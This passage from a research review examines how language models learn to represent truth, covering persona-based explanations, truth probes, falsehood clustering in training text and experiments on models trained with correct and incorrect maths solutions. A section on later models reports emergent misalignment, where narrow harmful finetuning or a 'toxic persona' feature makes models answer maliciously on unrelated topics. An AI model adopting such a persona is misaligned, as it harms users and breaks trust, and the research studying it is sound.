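| F | 97.8% | 45.3% | 90.8% | 25.0% |
| G (truthful) | 100% | 46.3% | 79.3% | 23.9% |

Both answers were present for every source. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both and then picks one according to the persona. They suggest this could explain why post-training makes models more truthful so easily, because it only has to change which answer the model picks, without teaching it a new one.

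The design of the corpus may partly explain why the network computes an answer it does not use. Even the truthful sources sometimes used the false reading, so a network with a low loss has to give some probability to each answer, and its last layer has to carry information about both. Training on perfectly consistent sources would put less pressure on a network to compute the unused answer.

Joshi and colleagues point out other differences between their data and real text. They labelled each equation with a token naming its source, whereas a language model usually has to infer the source. The encyclopedia experiment makes this less worrying, since Andreas's network inferred its authors from what they wrote. A harder problem is that Joshi and colleagues made the true and false readings about equally complex. If true answers are simpler to model than myths, or the other way round, that alone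 could favour one of them. Their truthful sources also agreed on almost everything, unlike real experts.

### Predicting Alpaca's truthfulness from the question

Joshi and colleagues also tested a real language model, Alpaca, on the TruthfulQA benchmark. Their probe reached an F1 score of about 65% from the question alone. It did no better than chance on the fixed instruction that preceded every question, then improved as the model processed more of the question. It also beat chance within five of the six largest question categories, so it was not relying only on topic. They take the improvement as a sign that the model infers a persona while it processes the question.

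The probe might instead have detected whether the model knew the answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained similar probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using ordinary trivia questions. These probes predicted from the question whether the model would answer correctly. They also worked on questions about birth years, the locations of cities and Olympic medals, but failed on mathematical word problems. Their scores correlated strongly with whether a model answered "I don't know", which suggests that they measured something like confidence. Few people hold false beliefs about who won gymnastics medals at the 1948 Olympics, so a difference between careful and careless sources is unlikely to explain these results.

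Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that a classifier given only a numerical summary of the question's text, not the model's activations, did slightly better than their probe on questions from the same collection but much worse on most other collections. Joshi and colleagues trained and tested their probe on random halves of a single benchmark, so features of the questions could be enough to explain its 65%. That result is compatible with persona inference but is not strong evidence for it.

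### Finetuning Alpaca on true and false answers

Joshi and colleagues also finetuned Alpaca, which means they trained the existing model further on a small dataset. They used 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, with either true or false answers, and tested the model on the other 164. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help the model answer a question about climate. Any change on the test questions would have to come from something more general, such as a persona.

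They also ran two controls, training on the same number of questions from either TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, or MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. These questions have no common false answers on the web, so training on them should give the model the same practice at answering questions without indicating whether the source is truthful. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers. GPT-judge is a model trained to rate truthfulness. The last column uses 83 questions about misconceptions, taken from another benchmark, BIG-bench.

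| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human raters | BIG-bench, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Finetuning on true answers nearly doubled truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and finetuning on false answers almost eliminated it. The improvement held on categories that the researchers left out of training, such as a group of 283 questions on specialised subjects including health and law. Training on 20% of the questions worked about as well as training on 80%. This makes sense if finetuning selects something the model already has, since so few examples could hardly teach it the facts.

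The controls rule out practice at answering questions as the explanation. They also show that true answers alone are not enough to raise truthfulness, because it fell after training on TriviaQA, whose answers are also true. Under the persona hypothesis, TriviaQA teaches the model little about whom to imitate, because careful and careless people give the same answer to most trivia questions.

The controls don't rule out an effect of answering style. As Joshi and colleagues note, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false presupposition, and "no" is often the correct answer. A model could learn to deny whatever the question assumes, which would also work on categories left out of training. Trivia questions require the opposite habit, supplying a name or a date, which might explain why training on TriviaQA made Alpaca worse.

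To test how much of this style a classifier absorbs, Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models to separate TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and length typical of a true one. Five of the nine scored below 50%, and the one based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 27%. After training on the benchmark's 476 more balanced questions, the Llama classifier scored 45%. The classifiers sorted answers and did not write them, so these results don't prove that Alpaca learned a style. Repeating the Alpaca finetuning on the balanced questions would test that more directly.

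The BIG-bench column is a partial check, since its questions come from elsewhere. Training on true answers raised the BIG-bench score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points on each figure, while training on false answers lowered it by more than 23. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that untruthfulness spreads beyond TruthfulQA than that truthfulness does.

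Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the shared features amount to truth or to something superficial that accompanies it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes their personas as lexical, meaning that they differ in wording, as an encyclopedia differs from a social media post. It finds that models can also acquire a truth signal without such cues, though more slowly.

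### Personas in later models

Researchers still use the persona hypothesis. For example, *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on work by Andreas and by Joshi and colleagues. The meaning of "persona" varies, however. Joshi and colleagues meant a cluster of speakers, while *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. That paper still calls the idea that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas a hypothesis.

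Some of the best evidence from large models concerns malice more than falsehood. Finetuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced this effect in an OpenAI model to a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in the activations that was strongest on pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters. Artificially activating this feature in the original model made it misbehave too.

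Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful finetuning. Because the models' training data is undisclosed, they searched a million web documents from a public corpus for text that activated such features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Finetuning on these documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but finetuning on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did. These results support the idea that a general type of speaker, learned from text, can control behaviour across topics. They also suggest that the form of later training data affects whether a model adopts that type.

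A model can imitate a source without changing what it represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical characters such as Darwin. They used the model's activations to score statements on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The model adopted the characters' identities 98% of the time. But after finetuning, claims that people of the period wrongly believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, scored only 0.05 higher. When challenged, the model stood by such claims 14% of the time.

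This resembles the arithmetic networks, which kept the true answer available while giving the false one. Other kinds of training had deeper effects. In a version of Llama with emergent misalignment, false statements about historical atrocities and their perpetrators moved up by 0.28. More intensive character training moved the period beliefs by 0.12, and the model then defended them 62% of the time. The idea that finetuning picks between two stored answers is therefore at best incomplete.

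In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) effectively repeated the false-answer experiment with a modern model, finetuning Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The finetuned model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but it still assigned higher probability to the true answers on multiple-choice questions. The results from a truth probe were less clear, because the probe separated the trained falsehoods from the truth less well as they became more wrong. The training also led to misaligned answers to unrelated questions. With mathematics, the share of such answers rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong answers to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones.

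In their hypothesis, Joshi and colleagues group people who are mistaken and people who lie in the same untruthful cluster. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a reason to separate them. They trained the model on false versions of 12 recent facts, using two kinds of data. One kind came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the other described a world in which the falsehood was true. For 11 of the 12 facts, training on the described world produced less misalignment than training on the assertions. This would be expected if the model associated the assertions with a liar and the described world with someone who believed it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues instead attribute the misalignment to a conflict between the model's output and what it still represents as true. They measured similar levels of traits such as dishonesty in the model's activations on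 the two kinds of data, which counts somewhat against the liar interpretation.

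## How a truth signal forms when false statements cluster together

Joshi and colleagues labelled every source in their arithmetic corpus, so a network could group the sources without checking their statements against stored facts. Real text has fewer such cues, since an unreliable writer can imitate the style of an encyclopedia. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues (2025), shows that a network can detect falsehood without these cues by comparing a statement with what it has memorized. Their explanation relies on the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

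False statements cluster to some extent when sources differ in reliability and each document has one source. In the earlier example of a reliable source that writes 90% of documents and an unreliable one that writes the rest, 11.5% of answers are wrong overall. If errors were spread randomly across documents, two answers in the same document would both be wrong 1.3% of the time. The actual figure is 5.1%, because most pairs of wrong answers come from the unreliable source.

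### What one bit of information is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial corpus of four-token sequences, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). A weighted coin flip T decides whether each sequence is true. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the set A of all attributes.

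A network that has memorized every correct attribute still has to predict y′. If it ignores the first pair, its best prediction gives g(x′) a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A| and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/|A|, where |A| is the number of attributes. If it has access to T, it can give g(x′) a probability of 1 in a true sequence, for a loss of 0, and give each attribute a probability of 1/|A| in a false one, for a loss of ln |A|.

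When |A| is large, a random draw almost never hits the correct attribute. A network that ignores T then has a loss of −ln ρ on true sequences and ln |A| − ln(1 − ρ) on false ones. Subtracting the losses of the network that knows T leaves −ln ρ and −ln(1 − ρ). The average saving is therefore

H₂(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain the coin flip is.

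| Share of true sequences, ρ | Saving on a true sequence | Saving on a false sequence | Average saving, H₂(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.056 |

Using T lowers the average loss most when true and false sequences are equally common. When 99% of sequences are true (ρ = 0.99), the reduction is small, and about four-fifths of it comes from the 1% that are false, where a network that ignored T would be confidently wrong.

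The network never receives T, but it can infer T almost perfectly from the first pair. If y differs from g(x), the sequence must be false, and if they match, it is almost certainly true, because a random draw from 512 attributes is correct only once in 512 times. A network that can compare y with g(x) can therefore get nearly the whole saving.

### How a one-layer network makes the comparison

To find out how a network might do this, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small transformer on 20 subjects and 20 attributes, with ρ = 0.8. It represents each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every entry has a readable meaning. There is an input entry for each token, an entry for each position in the sequence, and an output entry for each token that could come next. To predict y′, the network takes four steps:

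1. It starts with a vector that marks the current token, x′, and its position.
2. It multiplies the vectors for x, y and x′ by a value matrix, the only part that training changes, and adds the average of the results. A normal transformer learns how much weight to give each earlier token, a process called attention, but here the weights are equal.
3. It divides the vector by its length, a simple form of the layer normalization found in most transformers.
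4. It converts the output entries into probabilities.

After training, the value matrix treats subjects and attributes in opposite ways. For a subject x, it adds the stored attribute g(x) to the output entries with strength β₁ and subtracts x from the input entries with strength α₁. For an attribute y, it adds the subject that y belongs to with strength α₂ and subtracts y from the output entries with strength β₂. The position vectors also raise or lower all subjects or all attributes together, depending on which should come next.

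Suppose the subjects are countries and the attributes are their capitals. In "France Paris Japan", France adds Paris and subtracts France, while Paris adds France and subtracts Paris, so the contributions of the first two words cancel. In "France Rome Japan", Rome adds Italy and subtracts Rome, so nothing cancels. The table shows the calculation with all four strengths set to 3 for simplicity, and it omits the position vectors' effect on the outputs.

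| Entry when predicting Japan's capital | France Paris Japan | France Rome Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Input: France | 0 | −1 |
| Input: Italy | 0 | 1 |
| Output: Paris | 0 | 1 |
| Output: Rome | 0 | −1 |
| Output: Tokyo | 1 | 1 |
| Third position | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the vector | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √6 ≈ 2.45 |
| Tokyo after division by length | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Probability of Tokyo | 94% | 35% |

The last row uses the scaling factor from the experiments, about 9.1 for a network of this size. In the false sequence, Paris also gets 35% because nothing cancelled the memory of France's capital. An ideal predictor would give each of the 20 capitals 5%. The trained network had a similar flaw. Its forecasts on false sequences were flatter but still had small peaks at the stored attributes of both subjects.

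Normalization also lets a linear probe detect whether the first pair is true. The entry for the third position is 1 in both sequences before division, but afterwards it is 0.71 in the true sequence and 0.41 in the false one. A probe can therefore separate them with a threshold of about 0.55.

### What the theorems establish

Three theorems generalize this. One shows that any network with this kind of value matrix gives the correct second attribute a clear lead over all others after a true pair. After a false pair, the lead is zero because the first subject's stored attribute ties with the correct second attribute, as Paris tied with Tokyo.

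Another theorem concerns the vector at y, before the second subject arrives. Without normalization, no linear boundary there can separate true pairs from false ones. Swapping the capitals in the true pairs "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" gives two false pairs with the same four tokens. Before normalization, each token makes the same contribution wherever it appears, so the vectors for the true pairs have the same sum as those for the false pairs. A linear score must then have the same total over both sets, so it can't be above a threshold for both true pairs and below it for both false ones. Normalization divides each vector by its length, and lengths don't add up in this way, so separation becomes possible whenever α₁α₂ + β₁β₂ is not zero.

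The remaining theorem shows that, in a model without position vectors, three large training steps produce the value matrix described above, apart from errors that shrink as the number of subjects grows. Two of the steps train the model to predict y from x, and one trains it to predict y′ from the first three tokens.

Almost all the change in these steps comes from true sequences, which suggests that detecting falsehoods isn't why the network starts subtracting tokens. Because the network divides by the vector's length, it can make the right answer larger by making everything else smaller. When it has to name Japan's capital, the memory of Paris is irrelevant, and in true text the token "Paris" is always there to cancel it. A false attribute doesn't cancel that memory, so the vector stays longer, and the extra length acts as a signal of falsehood.

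### Memorization comes before truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of the networks, including attention and the token vectors. The main version used one layer, 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. During training, they repeatedly fitted linear probes to test whether the activations separated true sequences from false ones.

The network memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. At this stage it gave the stored attribute a probability near 1 in both true and false sequences, so it made confident errors on the false ones. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, at roughly the same time as the network began to give the stored attribute less probability in false sequences. By then it had processed nearly a million sequences, of which fewer than 10,000 were false. As in the smaller network, the probe did no better than chance before normalization.

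This order makes sense because a network can't compare y with g(x) until it has stored g(x). Memorizing a fact also reduces the loss much more than knowing T does. With 512 attributes, memorization reduces the loss on an attribute from about 6.2 to 0.1, and knowing T reduces it by another 0.056. Raising ρ makes this second reduction smaller. It also delayed the truth signal, but the signal still appeared at ρ = 0.999.

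The signal was fairly robust to the size of the network and the number of facts. A probe's AUC is the probability that it scores a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. When each token's vector had only 32 entries, the AUC stayed at chance. With 64 to 256 entries and between 512 and 4,096 subjects, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.96. In four out of five runs, networks with three layers instead computed the truth signal at y and then copied it to x′.

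The same pattern appeared with English sentences. CounterFact is a collection of factual statements, such as where someone works or which language they speak. Ravfogel and colleagues made false versions by replacing the attribute with another of the same kind, then paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. Small transformers with a more standard design again memorized first and developed a truth signal later. By the end of training, a probe on the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. These sentences are closer to real text, but the researchers still created the clustering themselves.

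### False context and steering in Llama 3

A model trained on ordinary text provides a less artificial test. If the model has learned that falsehoods cluster, false statements in its prompt should make it less confident of the right answer to an unrelated question. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, CounterFact statements about which languages people speak. They put either true or false statements of the same kind before each one and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct language.

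The loss on the correct language was 1.52 higher after two false statements than after two true ones, so the model gave that language a probability about 4.55 times lower. The false statements were about other people and gave the model no evidence about this person's language, so the result fits the hypothesis well.

It also fits a simpler explanation. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so a model could continue a list of people paired with the wrong languages without having learned anything about how falsehoods cluster in its training text. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) traced some of the harm from false examples in prompts to attention in a model's late layers, which can draw on those examples. Switching off only the late attention components had a similar effect on accuracy to removing the late layers. The model could still have a truth signal and use it through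 late attention. Comparing false statements with equally odd but true ones would help to separate the explanations.

In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3, a linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. The researchers also subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and added three times this difference to the activations in layer 11. This tended to make the correct language more probable, even after false context.

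This shows that changing activations along that direction can affect the answer. But the direction came from one kind of fact, so it might represent something narrower than truth, such as whether a name matches a language. Steering also doesn't prove that the model normally relies on the direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that models contain truth directions of varying generality, and that the most general ones may have no causal effect on whether a model's output is truthful.

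### Do real models learn in two phases?

Pythia-6.9B is an open model trained on web text and other sources. Its developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points in training, and Ravfogel and colleagues used them to look for the two phases. They tested whether the model could complete CounterFact statements, and whether a probe could tell if the preceding statements were true. They also measured how much more evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words after false context than after true context.

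| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC | Extra entropy after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The effect of false context kept growing after memorization slowed, which partly matches the artificial experiments. But all three measures rose together from early on, so there was no long period in which the model knew the facts without any truth signal. The researchers suggest this is because training keeps introducing new facts, so a real model never finishes memorizing.

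The mechanism also seems to differ. In Pythia, they found no evidence that normalization creates the separation. Instead, the truth signal built up gradually over many layers. They present their small network as one way a truth signal can arise, probably not the only one.

The signal also may not strengthen steadily on harder questions. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* studied the open models OLMo 3 and Apertus and found that models switched between what is true and what merely sounds true. OLMo 3's scores on common benchmarks stayed stable, so general noise is a poor explanation for the switching. The test on Pythia used plain statements about well-known people and places rather than surprising truths or common misconceptions. A model might get steadily better at recognising a mismatched name and language while remaining unreliable on a claim that sounds wrong but is true.

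### What the MAVEN-Fact statistics measure

Nothing described so far shows whether falsehoods cluster in natural text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence in the dataset from *MAVEN-Fact* (2024). Li, Peng and colleagues built it by labelling events mentioned in documents as certain, possible or unknown, and then labelling the certain and possible ones as positive or negative. Ravfogel and colleagues kept 71,274 mentions labelled "certain", from 2,913 documents, and treated the negative ones as false.

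By this measure, 2.1% of mentions were certainly false. Two mentions from the same document were both certainly false 0.090% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if they were independent. The variance between documents in the share of certainly false mentions was also 23% higher than expected by chance.

The clustering in MAVEN-Fact is statistically clear but weak. If one mention is certainly false, the chance that another in the same document is too rises from 2.1% to 4.3%. Knowing one mention's label removes only about 0.2% of the uncertainty about another's, though several labels together would remove more. In the artificial corpus with ρ = 0.99, finding one wrong attribute raises the chance that the sequence is false from 1% to 100%.

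A more serious problem is that the certain-negative label doesn't mean a sentence is false. Li and colleagues apply it to events that certainly will not happen or did not happen. Annotators judged this from the text alone, using cues such as "did not" and "prevent". In one example, a driver braked and reversed the engine but was unable to stop in time. The event "stop" is labeled certain-negative because the driver didn't stop, but the sentence that reports this may be true.

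An actual falsehood would usually get the opposite label. If an article stated without qualification that astronauts had found a city on the Moon, annotators following these rules would mark the discovery as certain to have happened. LDC's *FactBank 1.0*, an earlier dataset that introduced this style of labelling, describes an event's factuality as "a matter of perspective" and records it relative to particular sources. The labels therefore capture how a text presents an event, regardless of whether the text is right.

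Using only labels that express certainty also excludes much of the most relevant material. Under Li and colleagues' rules, a claim attributed to someone in the document counts only as possible. For example, one article reports allegations that militants bombed a bus because its operator had refused to pay them protection money, while the militants deny involvement. The payment is labelled as possibly not having happened, so the calculation leaves it out. Lies, rumours and accusations will often be left out for the same reason.

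Events that didn't happen also cluster for ordinary reasons. An article about a cancelled festival may mention the festival ten times. Under the annotation rules, if an event certainly didn't happen, the events listed as its preconditions didn't either, which adds some clustering. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but the texts come from the *MAVEN* dataset, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) built from Wikipedia, whose editors try to remove false claims.

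The MAVEN-Fact figures therefore show that non-events cluster but provide almost no evidence about whether false assertions do. The hypothesis is still plausible because authors differ in reliability. A direct test would fact-check assertions in many kinds of documents, then compare pairs from the same document with pairs from different documents on the same topic. It would also need to track who endorses each claim, because an article that debunks myths puts false statements next to true ones, even though its author may believe only the true ones. Counting every sentence in such an article equally would weaken the clustering.

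### Truth as the most frequent answer

The artificial corpus is built so that the correct attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. The network detects whether a statement agrees with that stored association. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, which means the signal would be wrong for imitative falsehoods. If most texts about broken mirrors repeated the myth that they bring seven years of bad luck, for example, such a network would store that myth, and a correct statement that nothing happens would produce the signal for falsehood.

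One improvement over the arithmetic corpus is that the labels "true" and "false" are no longer interchangeable, because a subject's true attribute stays the same while its false ones vary. A network can use this difference to select which statements to store as facts, even if nobody labels them.

But that advantage depends on errors being random, and people who get Australia's capital wrong tend to say Sydney. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real falsehoods have their own patterns, and *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) warns that internally consistent misinformation can be harder for models to filter out than diverse errors.

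Each of the English experiments also covered only one relation, such as a person's language or workplace, so they don't show whether a network would develop a single truth signal across many relations. A model of real text must store many facts about the same subject, such as France's capital, currency and president, and retrieve the right one. It must also handle connections between facts, such as that a person in Paris is also in France. The clustering in these corpora was also perfect, whereas a real author may be right about vaccines and wrong about tax.

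### Training without any false text

The experiments gave conflicting results on whether a network needs false text to develop the signal, as it might if the signal comes from contrasting true text with false text. The smallest network, with its fixed equal attention, developed the signal and could separate true sequences from false ones even when every training sequence was true. This fits the theorem in which almost all the learning comes from true sequences.

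When Ravfogel and colleagues also let attention change, the signal disappeared at ρ = 1. In a corpus with no false sequences, the first pair doesn't help predict the second attribute, so the network learns to attend only to x′. It then lacks the information to check whether y matches x. Their mathematical analysis explains why training on true sequences shifts attention toward x′, but not why the signal persists when the corpus contains a few false sequences.

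A large model also uses earlier text for many other purposes, such as keeping track of the topic, so removing false text from its training data might not have the same effect. In the small networks, the signal still emerged when only one training sequence in a thousand was false.

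## Which errors a model learns when its text gives conflicting answers

The errors in Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus were random, but people repeat many real falsehoods as consistently as facts. To test what difference this makes, Konstantin Krestnikov trained models from scratch on correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problems. His paper, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, first appeared in March 2026. The latest version, from November, covers models with 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters and withdraws some of the original claims.

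### Random slips and consistent rules

A typical problem is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution multiplies out the bracket and subtracts 4x to get 2x + 15. In a corpus with random errors, the wrong solution has a mistake at an unpredictable step and might end with 2x + 11. In a corpus with a consistent false rule, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type make the same mistake. The false rule for brackets multiplies only the first term, so 3 × (2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the final answer is 2x + 5.

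In the main experiments, half of the solutions are correct, and nothing in the text marks which ones. A model that only copied the frequencies in its corpus would give half its probability to correct answers. If a model gives them more than half, something other than frequency must favour them.

### Why one wrong answer is a misleading comparison

The usual test compares the probabilities a model gives to a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems on which the correct solution gets the higher probability. This test works when only one wrong answer is possible. With random errors there are many, and each gets only part of the half of the probability that goes to wrong answers.

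Suppose half the answers to a problem in the training text are correct, and the wrong half is split equally among N different answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/N. If N = 10, each wrong answer gets 0.05, a tenth of the correct answer's probability. Pair accuracy is then 100%, even though the model has no preference for truth.

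Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

share = p(correct) / (p(correct) + Σⱼ p(falseⱼ))

For N = 10 this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5, which is the right score for a model that only copies frequencies. The table compares the measures for such a model.

| Number of false forms | Probability of each | Pair comparison | Correct answer's share against one false form | Share against all false forms |
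|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Tie | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | Correct answer always wins | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.05 | Correct answer always wins | 91% | 50% |

### What the share measure found

Krestnikov used two kinds of corpus. In the paired corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears with a correct solution and again with a wrong one. In the unpaired corpus, correct and wrong solutions belong to different problems. All figures in the table are percentages.

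| Training text and measure | 3.5M parameters | 12M | 26M | 86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, paired corpus: pair accuracy | 72 | 84 | 89 | 87.4 |
| Random errors, paired corpus: share | 18.6 | 31.6 | 44.1 | 59.0 |
| Random errors, unpaired corpus: share | 50.2 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| Consistent rule, paired corpus: share | 43.5 | 45.8 | 46.4 | 48.8 |

The 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer when the errors were random. This is a real preference for the correct answer, but pair accuracy made it look about four times as far from 50% as it was.

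The shares at smaller sizes are very low partly because small models give some probability to answers that never occurred in training, and the measure counts all of it as false. Krestnikov checked this by training models on text with no false answers, where the share should be 100%. With 18 possible wrong answers in the sum, it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. A small model could therefore have a weak preference for truth and still get a very low share.

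The models showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule at any size. They favored the correct solution slightly less than 50% of the time because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable. When the solutions were of equal length, they favored the correct one 46.7% to 49.3% of the time.

The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution, always by the same amount, and left the rest of the working correct. Models gave the correct answer 62.6% of the probability at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million. This shows that a model can favor the correct answer even when the false rule is consistent, though Krestnikov has no tested explanation for it.

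### When falsehoods outnumber the truth

The consistent false rule had more effect as it became more common. Krestnikov tested this on the smallest model, using pair accuracy, which is reliable here because there is only one false form. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs. That figure rose to 85% when the rule supplied 70% of the solutions, and to 90% when it supplied 80%. A model that copied frequencies perfectly would rate the false answer as more probable in every pair once the false rule supplied more than half of the solutions. The rise was presumably more gradual because a very small network's probabilities are imprecise.

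Random errors had less effect than their share of the text would suggest, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct answer a probability of 20%, but models with 86 million parameters gave it 36%. This gap was at least as large as when errors and correct solutions were equally common.

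### When the model can predict the false answer

Unlike random error, a consistent rule allows only one wrong answer per problem, and the model can predict which one. To separate the effects of these two differences, Krestnikov kept the same set of about 17 possible wrong answers per problem and changed how answers were picked from that set for the corpus.

In the easiest version, the wrong answer was the true product plus a number from a fixed list of ten. The last digit of one number in the problem determined which entry to add. If that digit was 7, for example, the corpus might always add 3, making the wrong answer to 7 × 8 equal 59. Other versions used the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn. The table shows the correct answer's share of the probability, in percent.

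| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 474M parameters | 3.08B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| By a calculation that the models failed to learn | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| By the sum of three digits | 48.8 | Not tested |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2 | Not tested |
| By one digit | 43.4 | 43.7 |
| One consistent rule, with a single wrong answer | 49.9 | 49.3 |

The calculation in the second row was deterministic, but the model couldn't learn its pattern, so the errors had the same effect as random ones. The effect depended on whether the model could predict the error.

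The correct answer still held about 65% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the digit selected, so the 43% doesn't mean that the model believed the false answer. Together, the two figures imply that very roughly 43% of the probability went to the correct answer, a quarter to the selected wrong answer and a third to the other wrong answers. The model had partly learned the pattern. It may also have been less sure of its arithmetic, and Krestnikov could not separate these explanations.

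Whether a model can predict an error also depends on how much of the reasoning the text contains. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) finetuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on common algebra mistakes, including the faulty bracket rule. When the training examples included worked steps, the models reproduced a mistake on more than 90% of the problems where it applied. The rate stayed below 30% when the examples gave only the wrong final answers, however many there were, because such answers give little indication of the rule behind them.

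Models trained on a single mistake also applied it to problems where it did not belong. Adding one correct example for every four wrong ones limited this in many cases. Training on ten different mistakes at once did not cause this problem, and it raised accuracy on requests for a correct solution from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the contrast between mistakes helps a model tell correct reasoning from incorrect. However, all these models had first trained on thousands of correct solutions, whereas Krestnikov's started from scratch with a mix of truth and error.

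Some errors in worked solutions can also do more harm than others. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data with Algorithmic Chains of Thought*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) found that finetuned models coped well with heavy noise added to finished, correct solutions, but struggled with much less noise when each error carried through to later steps.

### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

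The "compression" in the paper's title refers to the idea that a network with limited capacity might favour the truth because one rule that solves every problem takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated errors. The paper's first version also claimed that the preference for truth rises with the complexity of the false system.

The paper's central evidence came from corpora with several false rules, one of which was chosen at random for each problem. This made the false system more complicated to describe. Pair accuracy rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two, and reached about 90% with ten. But adding a second rule also split the false half of the probability between two answers. The correct answer's share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, so the increase in pair accuracy came entirely from this split.

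Another experiment used a single false rule and varied how many constants a model had to memorize to apply it. At 86 million parameters, going from 1 constant to 64 raised the correct answer's share from 55.6% to 71.8% when the comparison included only the one wrong answer in the corpus. With 64 constants, the share was only 51.3% when the comparison included every answer the rule could have produced. Models that hadn't memorized the constants spread their probability over many wrong answers, so the narrower comparison overstated the correct answer's advantage.

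Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim about complexity, along with the claims that consistent errors score below chance, which was an effect of their length, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. Compression is now only a motivation for the experiments, which don't measure it. The remaining result is that models gave the truth a small advantage over errors they could not predict, and usually no advantage over errors they could predict.

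### Why a model can outperform its sources

Splitting distorts the measurement of preference, but it is useful when a model has to give one answer. In the example with ten false forms, a model is right half the time if it picks answers in proportion to their probability, and every time if it always gives the most probable one. A setting called the temperature controls this. At temperature 1, the program samples each token in proportion to its probability, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable one.

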